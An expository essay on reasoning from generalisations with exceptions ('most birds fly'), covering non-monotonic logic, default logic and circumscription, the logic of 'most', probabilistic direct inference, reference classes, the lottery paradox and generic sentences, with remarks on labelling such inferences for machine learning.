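# Reasoning from "most birds fly": generalisations with exceptions in logic, language and machine learning

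## Why "most birds fly" does not fit ordinary deduction

Defeasible reasoning leads to conclusions that are reasonable given the present information but that the reasoner may have to withdraw after learning more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) notes that it is common in everyday thought and in expert work such as medical diagnosis. In the field's standard example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird is right to expect Tweety to fly, and is also right to drop that expectation on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

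How good the first step is depends on the generalisation behind it. Here are six candidates:

1. All birds fly.
2. Most birds fly.
3. 90% of birds fly.
4. Birds usually fly.
5. Birds normally fly.
6. Birds fly.

Add "Tweety is a bird" to each and ask what follows about Tweety. Then add "Tweety is a penguin" and ask again.

With "all birds fly", ordinary deductive logic answers both questions. An argument is deductively valid when no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, there is no way for Tweety not to fly, so the argument is valid. The news about the penguin makes no difference. Every situation that fits the longer list of premises also fits the shorter list, so a conclusion that the shorter list guarantees is still safe when the list grows. Logicians call this property monotonicity. With Γ and Δ for sets of premises,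 φ for a conclusion and ⊢ for "follows":

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

In classical logic, "adding information never invalidates any conclusions" (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007, *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*). This suits mathematics, where nobody expects a new fact about triangles to undo a proof about them, but it causes trouble when a rule has exceptions. Suppose the premises imply that Tweety, a penguin, flies, and someone adds that no penguin flies. The premises now contradict each other, yet every earlier conclusion still follows. "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" can both be derived, along with every other sentence, so the reasoner has to give up a premise.

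With any of the other five premises, the argument is invalid. If there are ten birds and all of them except Tweety fly, then "most birds fly" and "90% of birds fly" are both true, and Tweety is a bird that does not fly. The two premises do have deductive consequences (at least one bird flies, and the birds that don't are a minority), but they don't settle whether Tweety flies. The same goes for "usually", "normally" and the bare "birds fly" on any reading that allows exceptions, because Tweety may be one of them.

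### Listing the exceptions

An obvious repair is to replace the loose generalisation with a strict rule, meaning a rule without exceptions. First-order logic, the standard formal language with "for all" and "there is", offers this one:

∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))

The universal formula "for every x, if x is a bird then x flies" is false if there is a single penguin. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) distinguishes counter-examples from exceptions. If bus and train are supposed to be the only ways to get to a school, and Bob arrives by car, then Bob is a counter-example and the generalisation must be rejected. Eve, a PhD student with a bursary, is an exception to "students have no salary", because people want to keep both the generalisation and the fact about her. The universal formula does not allow exceptions in this sense, so every flightless bird is a counter-example to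 it.

Writing the exceptions into the rule is difficult because people can keep finding more. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, discussed this in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), a draft reply to his colleague Marvin Minsky, who had used flightless birds to argue that logic was the wrong tool for common sense. McCarthy observes that if the rule is "every bird that is not an ostrich can fly", people immediately ask for more qualifications, "including some that no-one has ever heard of before". Qualifications that nobody has heard of can hardly be part of what everybody knows about birds. McCarthy called the difficulty of listing them all the qualification problem, and it is not limited to birds. *Defaults*, a set of lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), makes the same point about violins, which have four strings, except for toy violins and an open-ended list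 of other cases. Exceptions can also have exceptions. McCarthy remarks that an ostrich might fly if gravity were weak enough and the air dense enough.

Even if the list of exceptions were complete, a strict rule that every bird flies unless it is on the list would be hard to apply. To conclude that Tweety flies, a reasoner would first have to establish that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not dead, and so on, and "Tweety is a bird" establishes none of these. The loose generalisation is useful because it lets people draw the conclusion without checking. Brewka and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a university professor, Dr Jones. People conclude that she teaches from the bare fact that she is a professor. A strict rule that exempts abnormal professors, such as department chairs, does not let anyone conclude that Jones teaches until someone has shown that she is not abnormal.

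If deduction is the only means of reasoning, the catch-all rule "every bird flies unless something prevents it" means only that a bird can fly unless it can't, as McCarthy concedes. Sacco and colleagues find the same dilemma in the philosophy of science debate over laws that hold "other things being equal". A supposedly complete list of exceptions tends to be false, because one overlooked case refutes it, while a catch-all clause risks making the law trivially true.

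McCarthy kept the catch-all but changed the reasoning, proposing to presume that nothing prevents Tweety from flying unless there is information that something does. This makes the rule a default, a rule that licenses a conclusion unless something blocks it. The reasoning is then no longer monotonic, because a new fact can block a conclusion drawn without it. In a lecture, *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy described such methods as giving "rules of conjecture rather than rules of inference", though he thought them as formal and as open to mathematical study as deduction.

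### What the sentence means, and what one may conclude from it

The discussion so far has mixed two questions. One is what a sentence such as "birds fly" means, that is, what would make it true. The other is what a reasoner may conclude from it about a particular bird. Delgrande's *What's in a Default?* separates them. "Birds fly" is a claim about a class and mentions no individual, and its truth does not depend on anyone believing it. Inferring "Tweety flies" from it is reasonable or unreasonable, rather than true or false.

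Knowing what a generalisation means need not settle what to infer from it. The meaning of "90% of birds fly" is clear, at least for a fixed population, but it is still an open question whether a reasoner who is told that Tweety is a bird should believe that Tweety flies, believe it to degree 0.9, or withhold judgement. The question is harder if Tweety is a penguin. If 900 of 1,000 birds fly and 50 of the 1,000 are penguins, the premise is compatible with any number of flying penguins from none to fifty.

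The meaning of "birds fly" is itself in doubt. The sentence is a generic, a generalisation about a kind with no word for how many. "Most birds fly", "90% of birds fly" and "birds usually fly" are frequency statements, which give at least a rough quantity or rate. A test from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows the difference. A speaker asked how many ravens are black can reply "most ravens are black" but not "ravens are black". The two kinds of sentence can also differ in truth, since "books are paperbacks" is false but "books are usually paperbacks" is true. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are.

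Delgrande takes "birds normally fly" to be the best paraphrase of the generic "birds fly". He rejects "most birds fly" as a paraphrase because "birds fly" would still be true if someone held down every living bird. He finds "usually" ambiguous, since it can mean roughly what "most" means, or that the usual bird flies, which is close to "normally". Grammar doesn't help a reader or a program pick out generics either. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), a study of how AI models generalise from such sentences, notes that no known language marks them explicitly. "Tigers are striped" and "tigers are on the front lawn" have the same form, but only the first is about tigers in general.

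Cohen (1997), in *Default Reasoning and Generics*, proposes a common solution to the two problems: a default is good exactly when the matching generic is true. The proposal fills a gap, because consistency alone does not rule out bad defaults. A formal system could contain the default "birds drive trucks" without ever becoming inconsistent, so long as it also contained the facts that truck drivers are human and that birds are not. The falsity of "birds drive trucks" is a natural explanation of why the default is bad. But the truth of a generic does not always match the quality of the inference. Cohen grants that "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" may be true without giving anyone grounds to conclude that Boris, a Bulgarian, is good at weightlifting, and sets such sentences aside. Similarly, the truth of the generic about ticks is a poor reason to believe that a particular tick carries the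 disease. The generic about paperbacks is false, yet it is sensible to expect that an unseen book will be a paperback.

### Four verdicts

A reasoner can reach four verdicts on a conclusion about Tweety, rather than just yes or no. The conclusion may follow with certainty, which is deductive validity. It may be reasonable by default, meaning that the reasoner accepts it outright but is prepared to retract it. It may be probable to a stated degree, either a figure such as 0.9 or a bound such as "more than one half". Or the premises may not settle it.

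"By default" and "probable" are easy to confuse. Delgrande reports that the philosopher Henry Kyburg distinguished them by where the hedge goes. Probabilistic inference puts it in the conclusion, as in "Tweety flies, with probability 0.9". In default inference the conclusion is simply "Tweety flies", and the hedge applies to the step from premises to conclusion.

The table applies the four verdicts to the six premises. It adds the information about penguins in two stages because human readers already know that penguins don't fly, but a formal system has only the premises someone has written down.

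| Premise | Tweety is a bird | Tweety is also a penguin | No penguin flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds fly | Certain that Tweety flies | Certain that Tweety flies | The premises contradict each other |
| Most birds fly | Probable, above one half | Above one half if the figure for birds still applies; otherwise not settled | Certain that Tweety does not fly |
| 90% of birds fly | Probable, 0.9 | 0.9 if the figure for birds still applies; otherwise not settled | Certain that Tweety does not fly |
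| Birds usually fly | As for "most" or as for "normally" | As for "most" or as for "normally" | Certain that Tweety does not fly |
| Birds normally fly | Reasonable by default that Tweety flies | Still reasonable by default | Certain that Tweety does not fly |
| Birds fly | Reasonable by default that Tweety flies | Still reasonable by default | Certain that Tweety does not fly |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The probabilities assume that the reasoner knows nothing else that sets Tweety apart from other birds, and some theorists would draw the plain default conclusion that Tweety flies from "most birds fly". The third column has no premise about what penguins do, so "penguin" is no more informative there than "sparrow", and few people think that "Tweety is a sparrow" should cancel any conclusion. The last column is simple only because "no penguin flies" has no exceptions.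 If penguins merely tend not to fly, two defaults conflict, and the reasoner needs a principle for choosing between them.

### How far logic fails

Richer logics can express "most", but first-order logic cannot. No formula built from its quantifiers and the predicates "bird" and "flies" is true in exactly those situations where more than half the birds fly. Even in a logic that can express "most", the inference about Tweety is invalid, because the ten birds described above are a counterexample in any logic whose standard is deductive validity.

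Other logics change the inference itself. A few stay close to classical logic. *Default Reasoning Using Monotonic Logic* (Nutter, 1983), for example, adds a default operator to first-order logic and keeps monotonicity. Most give up monotonicity. According to Brewka and colleagues, Erik Sandewall proposed rules of the form "from A, unless B, infer C" in 1972. The best-known systems date from around 1980. They include default logic, which lets a reasoner apply a rule when its conclusion is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts, and McCarthy's circumscription, which assumes as few exceptions as the facts allow.

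The many available systems give different answers, and Delgrande gives examples in which the two famous ones, default logic and circumscription, go wrong. Suppose that birds normally fly, that bats normally fly, and that some animal is either a bird or a bat. It should be reasonable to conclude that the animal flies, but default logic does not allow this, because neither rule applies until the reasoner knows which animal it is. Now suppose that people who get a pay rise are normally happy, that people who break a leg are normally not happy, and that Chris has had a pay rise. Circumscription presumes no exceptions, so it follows that Chris is happy. If Chris had also broken a leg, one of the two rules would have an exception, so it also follows that Chris has not broken a leg. This second conclusion is absurd, because a pay rise is no evidence about whether someone has broken a leg.

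Most people can see which answer is wrong here. In harder cases they can't, and there is no agreed way to decide. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken quotes the philosopher John Horty, who called testing intuitions on examples "the only method that I know of in this area". Prakken thinks this method is very prone to error, because different people's intuitions conflict, logicians have spoiled theirs with too much formalism, and teaching lay people the reasoning patterns spoils theirs too. He would rather treat a puzzling intuition as a sign of some hidden assumption, and look for that assumption. The disagreement has lasted. In *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a 2023 manifesto by specialists in the field, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues write that how to ensure the correct inferences "still remains a challenge", and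 that arguably nobody yet knows how to represent and reason fully with "birds normally fly".

This matters in practice for machine learning because reasoning with exceptions has no definition of the right answer that everyone accepts. For deduction, by contrast, a program can generate millions of training examples and label each one correctly, as is done for synthetic deduction corpora, because the definition of validity determines the label. Computation is a lesser problem. Brewka and colleagues explain that a search will eventually find a proof of any valid first-order conclusion and that first-order default logic offers no such guarantee, but a puzzle about a handful of named birds is small enough to compute in either logic.

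There is some agreement about which default inferences are correct. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of default reasoning and treated 15 of the patterns as uncontroversial. They scored the models against expert judgement but took no position on whether people ought to reason as the experts do. A programmer who generates labels automatically has to take a position, if only by choosing a formal system. If the programmer used circumscription to check answers, the training set would include "Chris has not broken a leg" as a correct answer.

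## Reading the sentence as a proportion

The simplest reading of "most birds fly" is that it states a proportion. Someone could in principle count all birds, count those that fly, and compare the numbers. On this reading, "90% of birds fly" gives the proportion as a figure, and "birds usually fly" and "birds fly" are looser statements of the same kind.

One advantage of this reading is that it gives a condition under which the generalisation is true, which many systems of default reasoning lack. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues point out in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996) that default logic lets a reasoner adopt both "birds typically fly" and "birds typically do not fly" without contradiction, because it describes how to use such rules but not what they mean. If the two sentences report proportions, they contradict each other, because fliers and non-fliers cannot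 both be the majority.

Proportions also help people use generalisations to make decisions. Bacchus and colleagues describe a doctor who knows that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that a patient called Eric has jaundice. To choose a treatment, the doctor needs to know how likely Eric is to have hepatitis, and the 80% is an obvious starting point. Conclusions drawn from proportions can also be revised without a special mechanism. The proportion of penguins that fly is lower than the proportion of birds that do, so a reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin can lower the estimated probability that Tweety flies and still believe every premise about birds.

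### What "most" means

"Most A are B" is true when more As are B than are not:

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|

Here A ∩ B is the set of As that are B, A − B is the set of As that are not, and the bars stand for the number of members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives this definition. For a finite class, it means that more than half of the As are B. If there are no As, "most A are B" is false, because zero is not greater than zero, whereas logicians normally count "all A are B" as true in that case.

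First-order logic has no formula for "most birds fly" because each formula can distinguish numbers only up to a fixed limit. "At least three birds fly" can be written as "there is an x, a y and a z, all different, and each is a bird that flies". Every further bird requires another quantifier. Suppose a formula with k nested quantifiers is proposed for "most birds fly". Take one aviary with k fliers and k flightless birds, and another with k + 1 fliers and k flightless birds. Checking the formula never involves more than k birds at a time, so it has the same truth value in both aviaries. But "most birds fly" is true only in the second, so the formula fails, whatever the value of k.

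The same difference appears in how much memory a simple machine needs. Suppose a machine reads a list of birds, each marked as a flier or not. It can check "all birds fly" by recording only whether it has found a flightless bird, but to check "most birds fly" it needs a running tally, which may grow as long as the list does. The encyclopedia entry reports Johan van Benthem's theorem that first-order logic can define exactly those quantifiers that a very simple finite machine, one that never cycles between states, can check. Checking "most" requires a machine with memory that can expand.

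Adding a phrase such as "for most things x" to the logic does not help by itself. "For most x, if x is a bird then x flies" is true in a zoo of 1,000 animals with 100 birds, none of which fly, because the other 900 animals satisfy the conditional trivially. "For most x, x is a bird and x flies" requires flying birds to make up most of the zoo. What the sentence needs is an operator that takes two sets, the birds and the fliers, and compares them. Logicians call such operators generalised quantifiers, and the familiar quantifiers are special cases:

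| Sentence | Condition |
|---|---|
| All A are B | \|A − B\| = 0 |
| Some A are B | \|A ∩ B\| > 0 |
| Most A are B | \|A ∩ B\| > \|A − B\| |

How much the failure of first-order logic matters is open to debate. Walsh (2026), in *The Generalized Quantifiers of Natural Language Are Predicatively Definable*, cautions against making too much of it, because "most" is definable in second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets and relations. This makes it possible to compare the sizes of two sets by pairing their members. Most birds fly if every flightless bird can be paired with a different flying bird, but not every flying bird can be paired with a different flightless one.

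### What follows from "most"

The definition is about numbers, so we can determine which inferences are valid by counting. Suppose that, of 100 birds, 60 sing and 55 fly. Then at least 15 do both. Only 40 birds do not sing, so even if all 40 fly, the other 15 fliers must sing.

In general, if a share p of the As are B and a share q of the As are C, the share that are both is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that number is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. In the example, this share lies between 0.15 and 0.55. When p and q are both above one half, their sum is above 1, so some As must be both B and C. "Most A are B" and "most A are C" therefore deductively imply that some B are C.

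They do not imply that most A are both, since 15 birds in 100 is not a majority. With three properties, it does not even follow that some A have all three. If one of three birds cannot fly, another cannot sing and the third cannot swim, but each can do the other two things, then most of them fly, most sing and most swim, yet none does all three.

A strict rule can validly follow a "most" premise. If most A are B and all B are C, then most A are C, because every A that is B is also C. For example, if most birds fly and everything that flies has wings, then most birds have wings. *Knowledge Reasoning Involving Four Types of Syllogisms* (2025) uses a weaker form of this inference, which concludes only that some A are C, as one of its two basic axioms.

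When the strict rule comes first, no conclusion follows. "All penguins are birds" and "most birds fly" are both true, yet no penguin flies. If all members of a class have a property, so do all members of every subclass. If most members have a property, then most also have any wider property, but the same need not hold for a subclass or a larger class. On this reading, the rule about birds never applied to penguins as such, so no conclusion has to be withdrawn when penguins turn out not to fly.

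Chaining two "most" premises fails for a similar reason. Suppose there are 10 As, of which 6 are B, and 100 Bs, of which 94 are C, and that none of those 94 is an A. Then most As are B and most Bs are C, but the 6 As that are B are exactly the 6 Bs that are not C. So at least 6 of the 10 As are not C, and possibly none of the 10 is C. Raising the proportions does not remove the problem as long as B can be much larger than A.

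Some valid inferences with "most" are much harder to see. Suppose that all the drummers are in the band, most of the band are singers, all the singers are in the choir, and most of the choir are drummers. It follows that at least one drummer is a singer. If none were, the drummers would all belong to the non-singing minority of the band, so there would be fewer drummers than singers. But by the same argument about the choir, there would also be fewer singers than drummers, which is a contradiction.

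Logicians have tried to find all such inferences. *Syllogistic Logic with "Most"* (Endrullis and Moss, 2015) gave a proof system for sentences of the forms "all X are Y", "some X are Y" and "most X are Y", where "most" means strictly more than half of a finite class. The system is sound, so it proves only valid conclusions, and complete, so it proves every valid conclusion in that language. In the 2019 version, Endrullis and Moss showed that a program can decide in polynomial time whether an inference is valid, which roughly means that the running time stays manageable as the number of premises grows. They also showed that the system needs infinitely many rules.

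In *Majority Digraphs*, Lai, Endrullis and Moss (2015) studied a language whose only basic sentences have the form "most X are Y", which can be combined using "and", "or" and "not". If most A are B but not most B are A, then B must have more members than A. The language's central principle follows from this. If most A are B, most B are C and most C are A, at least one of the three statements must also hold in reverse, because otherwise each class in the circle would be larger than the one before it, which is impossible. Lai and colleagues proved that every valid inference in the language follows from this principle, applied to circles of every length, together with propositional logic and the rule that the classes in a true "most" sentence are not empty.

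They also found that the same patterns of such statements are possible for any threshold, including "more than 1%", "more than half" and "more than 99%". The threshold matters once the language contains "some", because two 60% shares of the same group must overlap, while two 40% shares need not.

These results are a limited guide to human reasoning. Moss (2017) admits in a short survey, *Reasoning About the Sizes of Sets*, that some of the axioms are so complicated that probably nobody has used them in real life. Exact numbers don't simplify the rules either. In *No Syllogisms for the Numerical Syllogistic*, Pratt-Hartmann proved that no finite set of syllogism-like rules is complete for sentences with "at least" and "at most" a given number. But a program needs only a correct procedure, and a fast one exists for "all", "some" and "most", so it can label these inferences as reliably as ordinary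 deductions.

### "Most", "many", "usually"

Ordinary speakers may not use "most" exactly as defined. If 51 of 100 birds fly, "more than half of the birds fly" is true, but "most of the birds fly" sounds like an exaggeration. One explanation is that "most" does mean any majority, but the speaker is being misleading because they could have said "just over half". Another is that "most" means well over half, with no sharp cutoff.

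Many inferences hold whether "most" means more than half or requires a higher share, such as 70%. On either reading, "most A are B" and "most A are C" imply that some B are C, because each premise puts the share above half. The inference from "most A are B" and "all B are C" to "most A are C" works at any threshold, provided it stays the same in the premise and the conclusion. The threshold does matter for denials. If "most" means more than half, "It is not true that most birds sing" implies that at most half of birds sing, but with a 70% threshold the share could be 65%.

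"Many" and "few" are harder to read as proportions, because no fixed share defines them. If 5% of students normally fail an exam and 30% failed this year, many students failed, but if 30% of voters in a safe seat supported the sitting member, few did. The standard depends on what the speaker expected or is comparing with, and sometimes "many" refers to a number rather than a share, as in "many people came to the march". A reasoner who hears "many birds migrate" therefore learns that some do and that the number is large by some standard, but not that a given bird is more likely than not to migrate.

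With "usually" and "often", we must also decide what to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits David Lewis with observing that such adverbs behave like quantifiers. "Dogs never meow" means roughly the same as "no dogs meow", and "birds usually fly" can likewise mean that most birds fly. But the entry also discusses "people usually are grateful to firemen who rescue them", which can mean that in most pairs of a person and a fireman who rescued that person, the person is grateful.

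Counting pairs and counting people can give opposite answers. Suppose one man has had 20 rescuers and is grateful to all of them, while nine other people have had one rescuer each and are not grateful. Gratitude is present in 20 of the 29 pairs, so "usually" is true of the pairs, but it is false of the people, because nine of the ten are ungrateful. Walsh also counts pairs for "cats usually like dogs", comparing the cat–dog pairs in which the cat likes the dog with those in which it doesn't.

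The adverb may also describe a proportion of occasions. "Ann usually cycles to work" is about days, and on that reading "birds usually fly" would be about how birds spend their time or get about, rather than how many of them can fly. Bacchus and colleagues show that a sentence can combine proportions of occasions with proportions of individuals. To interpret "people who normally go to bed late normally rise late", one first finds the share of days on which each person goes to bed late or rises late, and then compares groups of people. "People who go to bed late typically rise late the next morning" needs only a single count of late nights and the mornings after them.

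"Often" also requires a smaller proportion than "usually". "Flights from this airport are often late" could be true if three in ten were late, so it gives no reason to expect that the next flight will be late. In general, a frequency statement supports an estimate about another instance of whatever it counts, so a statement that counts flights supports an estimate about a flight, not an airline.

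### From the share to Tweety

So far all the conclusions have been about classes. The step from a share to an individual is called direct inference. Suppose that there are 1,000 birds, that 900 of them fly, and that 50 of the 1,000 are penguins, none of which fly. For each description of Tweety, divide the number of fliers that fit it by the number of birds that fit it:

| What the reasoner knows about Tweety | Fliers / birds that fit | Probability that Tweety flies |
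|---|---|---|
| A bird | 900 / 1,000 | 0.9 |
| A bird but not a penguin | 900 / 950 | about 0.947 |
| A penguin | 0 / 50 | 0 |

Learning that Tweety is a penguin lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0, but the premise "90% of birds fly" remains true. The probabilities are also consistent, since the average for other birds and penguins, weighted by group size, is 0.947 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9.

A practical reason to go by the narrower class is that it leads to more correct guesses. Someone who must guess about each of the 1,000 birds, knowing only that they are birds, does best by saying "flies" every time, and is right 900 times. Someone who can also recognise penguins says "doesn't fly" for the 50 penguins and "flies" for the other 950 birds, and is right 950 times.

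Still, neither logic nor probability theory requires a reasoner with limited information to adopt a share, which is a fact about a population, as a degree of belief. Bacchus and colleagues observe that the only necessary connection between the two is that both obey the axioms of probability. And 0.9 would be a poor degree of belief that a bird in the wing-injury ward of an animal hospital can fly.

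### Choosing the reference class

Every individual belongs to many classes with different shares of fliers, and the class whose share a reasoner uses is the reference class. Tweety is a bird, a penguin, a zoo animal and a thing with a name. The standard advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. The qualification is needed because the narrowest class contains only Tweety, and whether its share of fliers is 0 or 1 is what the reasoner wants to find out.

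Bacchus and colleagues collect cases in which this advice goes wrong. In one, Eric, who has jaundice, belongs to the class "jaundiced patients who do not have hepatitis, plus Eric". This class is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and the doctor has excellent statistics showing that almost nobody in it has hepatitis. Following the advice, the doctor would set the 80% aside and conclude that Eric almost certainly does not have hepatitis.

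The class is obviously rigged, but it is hard to say in general what is wrong with it. Henry Kyburg and John Pollock, who developed Reichenbach's idea, restricted the allowable classes in ways that rule out "either-or" classes like this one. But this also excludes some useful statistics. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a figure for Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, among babies who belong to either of two affected populations.

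A narrow class can also be too poorly known to be useful. Suppose that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and that all anyone knows about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. Taking the narrowest class gives a magpie a probability between 0 and 0.99. Kyburg added a rule for such cases, which is to use the wider class if its figure is more precise and does not conflict with the figure for the narrower one.

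Neither rule helps when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Fred, for example, has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease develops in 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but there are no figures for people in both groups. Kyburg's system then gives Fred's probability of heart disease as the interval from 0 to 1, so learning a second relevant fact about him removes the estimate that the first one supported. The interval is defensible, since the two figures are compatible with almost any rate among people in both groups. But Bacchus and colleagues object that degrees of belief are meant to guide action when deduction gives no answer, and a reasoner with conflicting evidence still has to act.

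### Counting possible worlds

Their own proposal, the random-worlds method, does without reference classes. List every possible world of a given size, that is, every way of deciding which individuals have which properties and relations. Treat all these worlds as equally likely, throw out those that conflict with what the reasoner knows, and look at the rest:

degree of belief in φ = (worlds where φ and all the premises hold) / (worlds where all the premises hold)

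If a world has ten birds, including Tweety, and the premise is that exactly nine fly, there are ten possibilities, one for each bird that might be the flightless one. Tweety flies in nine of them, so the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.9. Direct inference here follows from counting rather than being assumed as a separate principle.

Irrelevant information does not change the answer. If Tweety is yellow, each of the ten possibilities still combines with equally many ways of colouring the other birds, so the answer remains 0.9. The same happens if Tweety is a penguin and the premises contain nothing else about penguins. If we add the premise that no penguin flies, this leaves only the worlds where Tweety is the flightless bird, and the answer drops to 0.

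In the full method, Bacchus and colleagues read "80% of patients" as "approximately 80%", within some small tolerance, because an exact reading would imply that the number of patients is a multiple of five, which speakers don't mean. Since the size of the world is usually unknown but large, they use the value that the fraction approaches as the world grows and the tolerance then shrinks. Sometimes the fraction approaches no single value, and then the method gives no degree of belief.

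The language can also express more than most default systems can, such as that elephants typically like zookeepers but typically do not like the zookeeper Fred. The first part is about pairs of elephants and zookeepers, and the second is about elephants alone. The sensible conclusions are that the elephant Clyde likes Eric, another zookeeper, but does not like Fred. Bacchus and colleagues show that simpler systems have trouble even stating the premises without writing an exception for Fred into the general rule.

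The weak point is the assumption that all worlds are equally likely. Suppose we know that exactly nine of the ten birds fly, that no penguin flies and that Tweety is not a penguin. Counting worlds gives a probability of 18/19, about 0.947, that Tweety flies. This matches the figure for the 1,000 birds, but in that example the number of penguins was a premise. Here the number is unknown, and the precise figure depends on the method in effect assuming, for lack of information, that a flightless bird is as likely as not to be a penguin.

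The assumption gives a worse result for Fred. Suppose for simplicity that he is the only person who both smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. The cholesterol figure gives a ratio of 15 to 85 between worlds where he gets heart disease and worlds where he doesn't, and the smoking figure gives a ratio of 9 to 91. Multiplying them gives 0.15 × 0.09 against 0.85 × 0.91, or a probability of about 0.017. This is lower than either figure, though most people would expect two risk factors to be worse than one. It happens because counting worlds gives every such property a probability of one half before any premises are added. Both 15% and 9% are below that, so each counts as evidence against heart disease.

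Equal weights also prevent learning from examples. If 99 named birds all fly, and no premise states what proportion of birds fly, the hundredth bird flies in exactly half of the remaining worlds. Bacchus and colleagues call learning important but concentrate on the step from known statistics to individuals, and their method is best judged on that. The method also assumes that the premises contain everything the reasoner knows. This condition is hard for a person to meet but easy to meet in an artificial puzzle, where the author writes all the premises.

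### From probable to accepted

A probability of 0.9 that Tweety flies is not the same as the plain conclusion "Tweety flies". The natural way to get from one to the other is to set a threshold, such as 0.9, accept any statement at least that probable, and reason from it as if it were true.

The threshold rule fails when conclusions are combined. Suppose each of ten birds has a 0.9 probability of flying, and the cases are independent, meaning that news about one bird does not affect the estimate for another. The threshold allows the reasoner to accept "this bird flies" for each of the ten. Anyone who accepts ten statements seems committed to accepting that all ten are true. But the probability that all ten birds fly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the reasoner has accepted something that is probably false.

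Without independence, the probability that all ten birds fly can be higher or lower. It is 0.9 if either all ten fly or none do, and 0 if exactly one is flightless and nobody knows which. With a higher threshold, the same problem arises after more conclusions. At 0.99, the probability that all the conclusions are true falls below one half once there are 69 independent ones.

Another problem with thresholds is that using one accepted conclusion as a premise can overturn another, even when no new information has arrived. Suppose that 60 of the 100 birds sing, 55 fly and exactly 15 do both, and that the reasoner accepts anything more probable than not. Tweety, one of the 100, probably sings and probably flies, so the reasoner accepts both. But if the reasoner then treats "Tweety sings" as an established premise, it must switch to "Tweety does not fly", because only 15 of the 60 singers fly.

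Kyburg's lottery paradox is the clearest version of this problem. A lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so it seems reasonable to accept, for any given ticket, that it will lose. Together, these conclusions imply that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the fact that one will win.

One solution is to give up the principle that whoever accepts two statements should accept both together. The reasoner may then believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will, but can no longer freely combine conclusions, which is much of what makes them useful. Another solution is to deny that the reasoner may conclude of any particular ticket that it will lose. Circumscription prevents this conclusion because, for each ticket, it leaves open some possibilities in which that ticket wins. Bacchus and colleagues reply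 that the lottery looks like an ideal case for default reasoning, since someone who buys a ticket should go about their life assuming it won't win.

Their own solution is to accept a statement outright only when its degree of belief is 1 in the limit of ever larger worlds. They read "birds typically fly" as "almost all birds fly", where the share that fly approaches 1. This reading is related to theories that give exceptions an infinitesimal probability. As a lottery grows without limit, the chance that any named ticket wins approaches zero, and so does the chance that any ticket on a fixed list wins. The reasoner can therefore accept that every ticket on the list will lose and also that some ticket will win.

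The "almost all" reading also solves a puzzle from David Poole. Suppose that every species of bird lacks some feature that birds typically have. A reasoner who concludes that Tweety is typical in every respect has then described a bird that belongs to no species. If "typically" means "most", the premises are consistent, as the example of the three birds that fly, sing or swim showed. If it means "almost all", they are inconsistent, because each species must be a negligible part of all birds, and a fixed number of negligible parts cannot add up to the whole. The drawback of this solution is that we can never simply accept that a bird flies because 90% of birds do, or that a ticket will lose because the lottery has 1,000 tickets.

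A more radical reply is to keep the probabilities and never accept anything that is merely probable. The paradox then cannot arise, because it is consistent to give each ticket a 0.999 probability of losing and "all the tickets lose" a probability of 0.

Keeping the degree of belief often leads to better decisions too. Suppose a net over an enclosure costs £10, losing the bird inside would cost £200, and the probability that the bird can fly is 0.1. Someone with a threshold of 0.9 accepts that it can't fly and doesn't buy the net. Someone who keeps the degree of belief compares £10 with an expected loss of £20 and buys the net. How sure one needs to be depends on the stakes, so no single threshold suits every decision.

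But a complete set of probabilities for ten yes-or-no questions takes 1,023 numbers, unless the reasoner assumes that some of the questions are independent. People's premises rarely supply that much information. "Most birds fly" implies only that each bird's probability of flying is above one half, so the probability that ten birds all fly could be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, if most As are B and most Bs are C, the share of As that are C could be anything from none to all. A reasoner who holds only probabilities, and never accepts a statement outright, will often have to answer that the premises do not settle the matter, where most people would have said that Tweety flies.

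Exact figures make the policy easier to follow, and a training example can use the probability as its label. A bare generic such as "birds fly" has no figure. A reasoner could supply one by reading it as "most birds fly", but reading "ticks carry Lyme disease" the same way would make it false, because most ticks don't carry it.

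## What makes "birds fly" true

People also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80% of books are. They accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these examples to show how hard generics are to analyse. No minimum share of members explains all these judgements, because any minimum low enough to make the mosquito sentence true would also make the paperback sentence true.

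*The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019) discusses two even stranger examples, both from Cohen. Suppose all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happen to have even social security numbers. "All Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" is then true, but the same sentence without "all" still sounds false. Or suppose Mary's job is to handle an office's mail from Antarctica, but none has ever arrived. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" still sounds true. This sentence is about one person's habits rather than a kind, but many linguists expect a single theory to cover both types of sentence.

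| Sentence | Share with the property | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers are striped | Nearly all | True |
| Ducks lay eggs | At most half | True |
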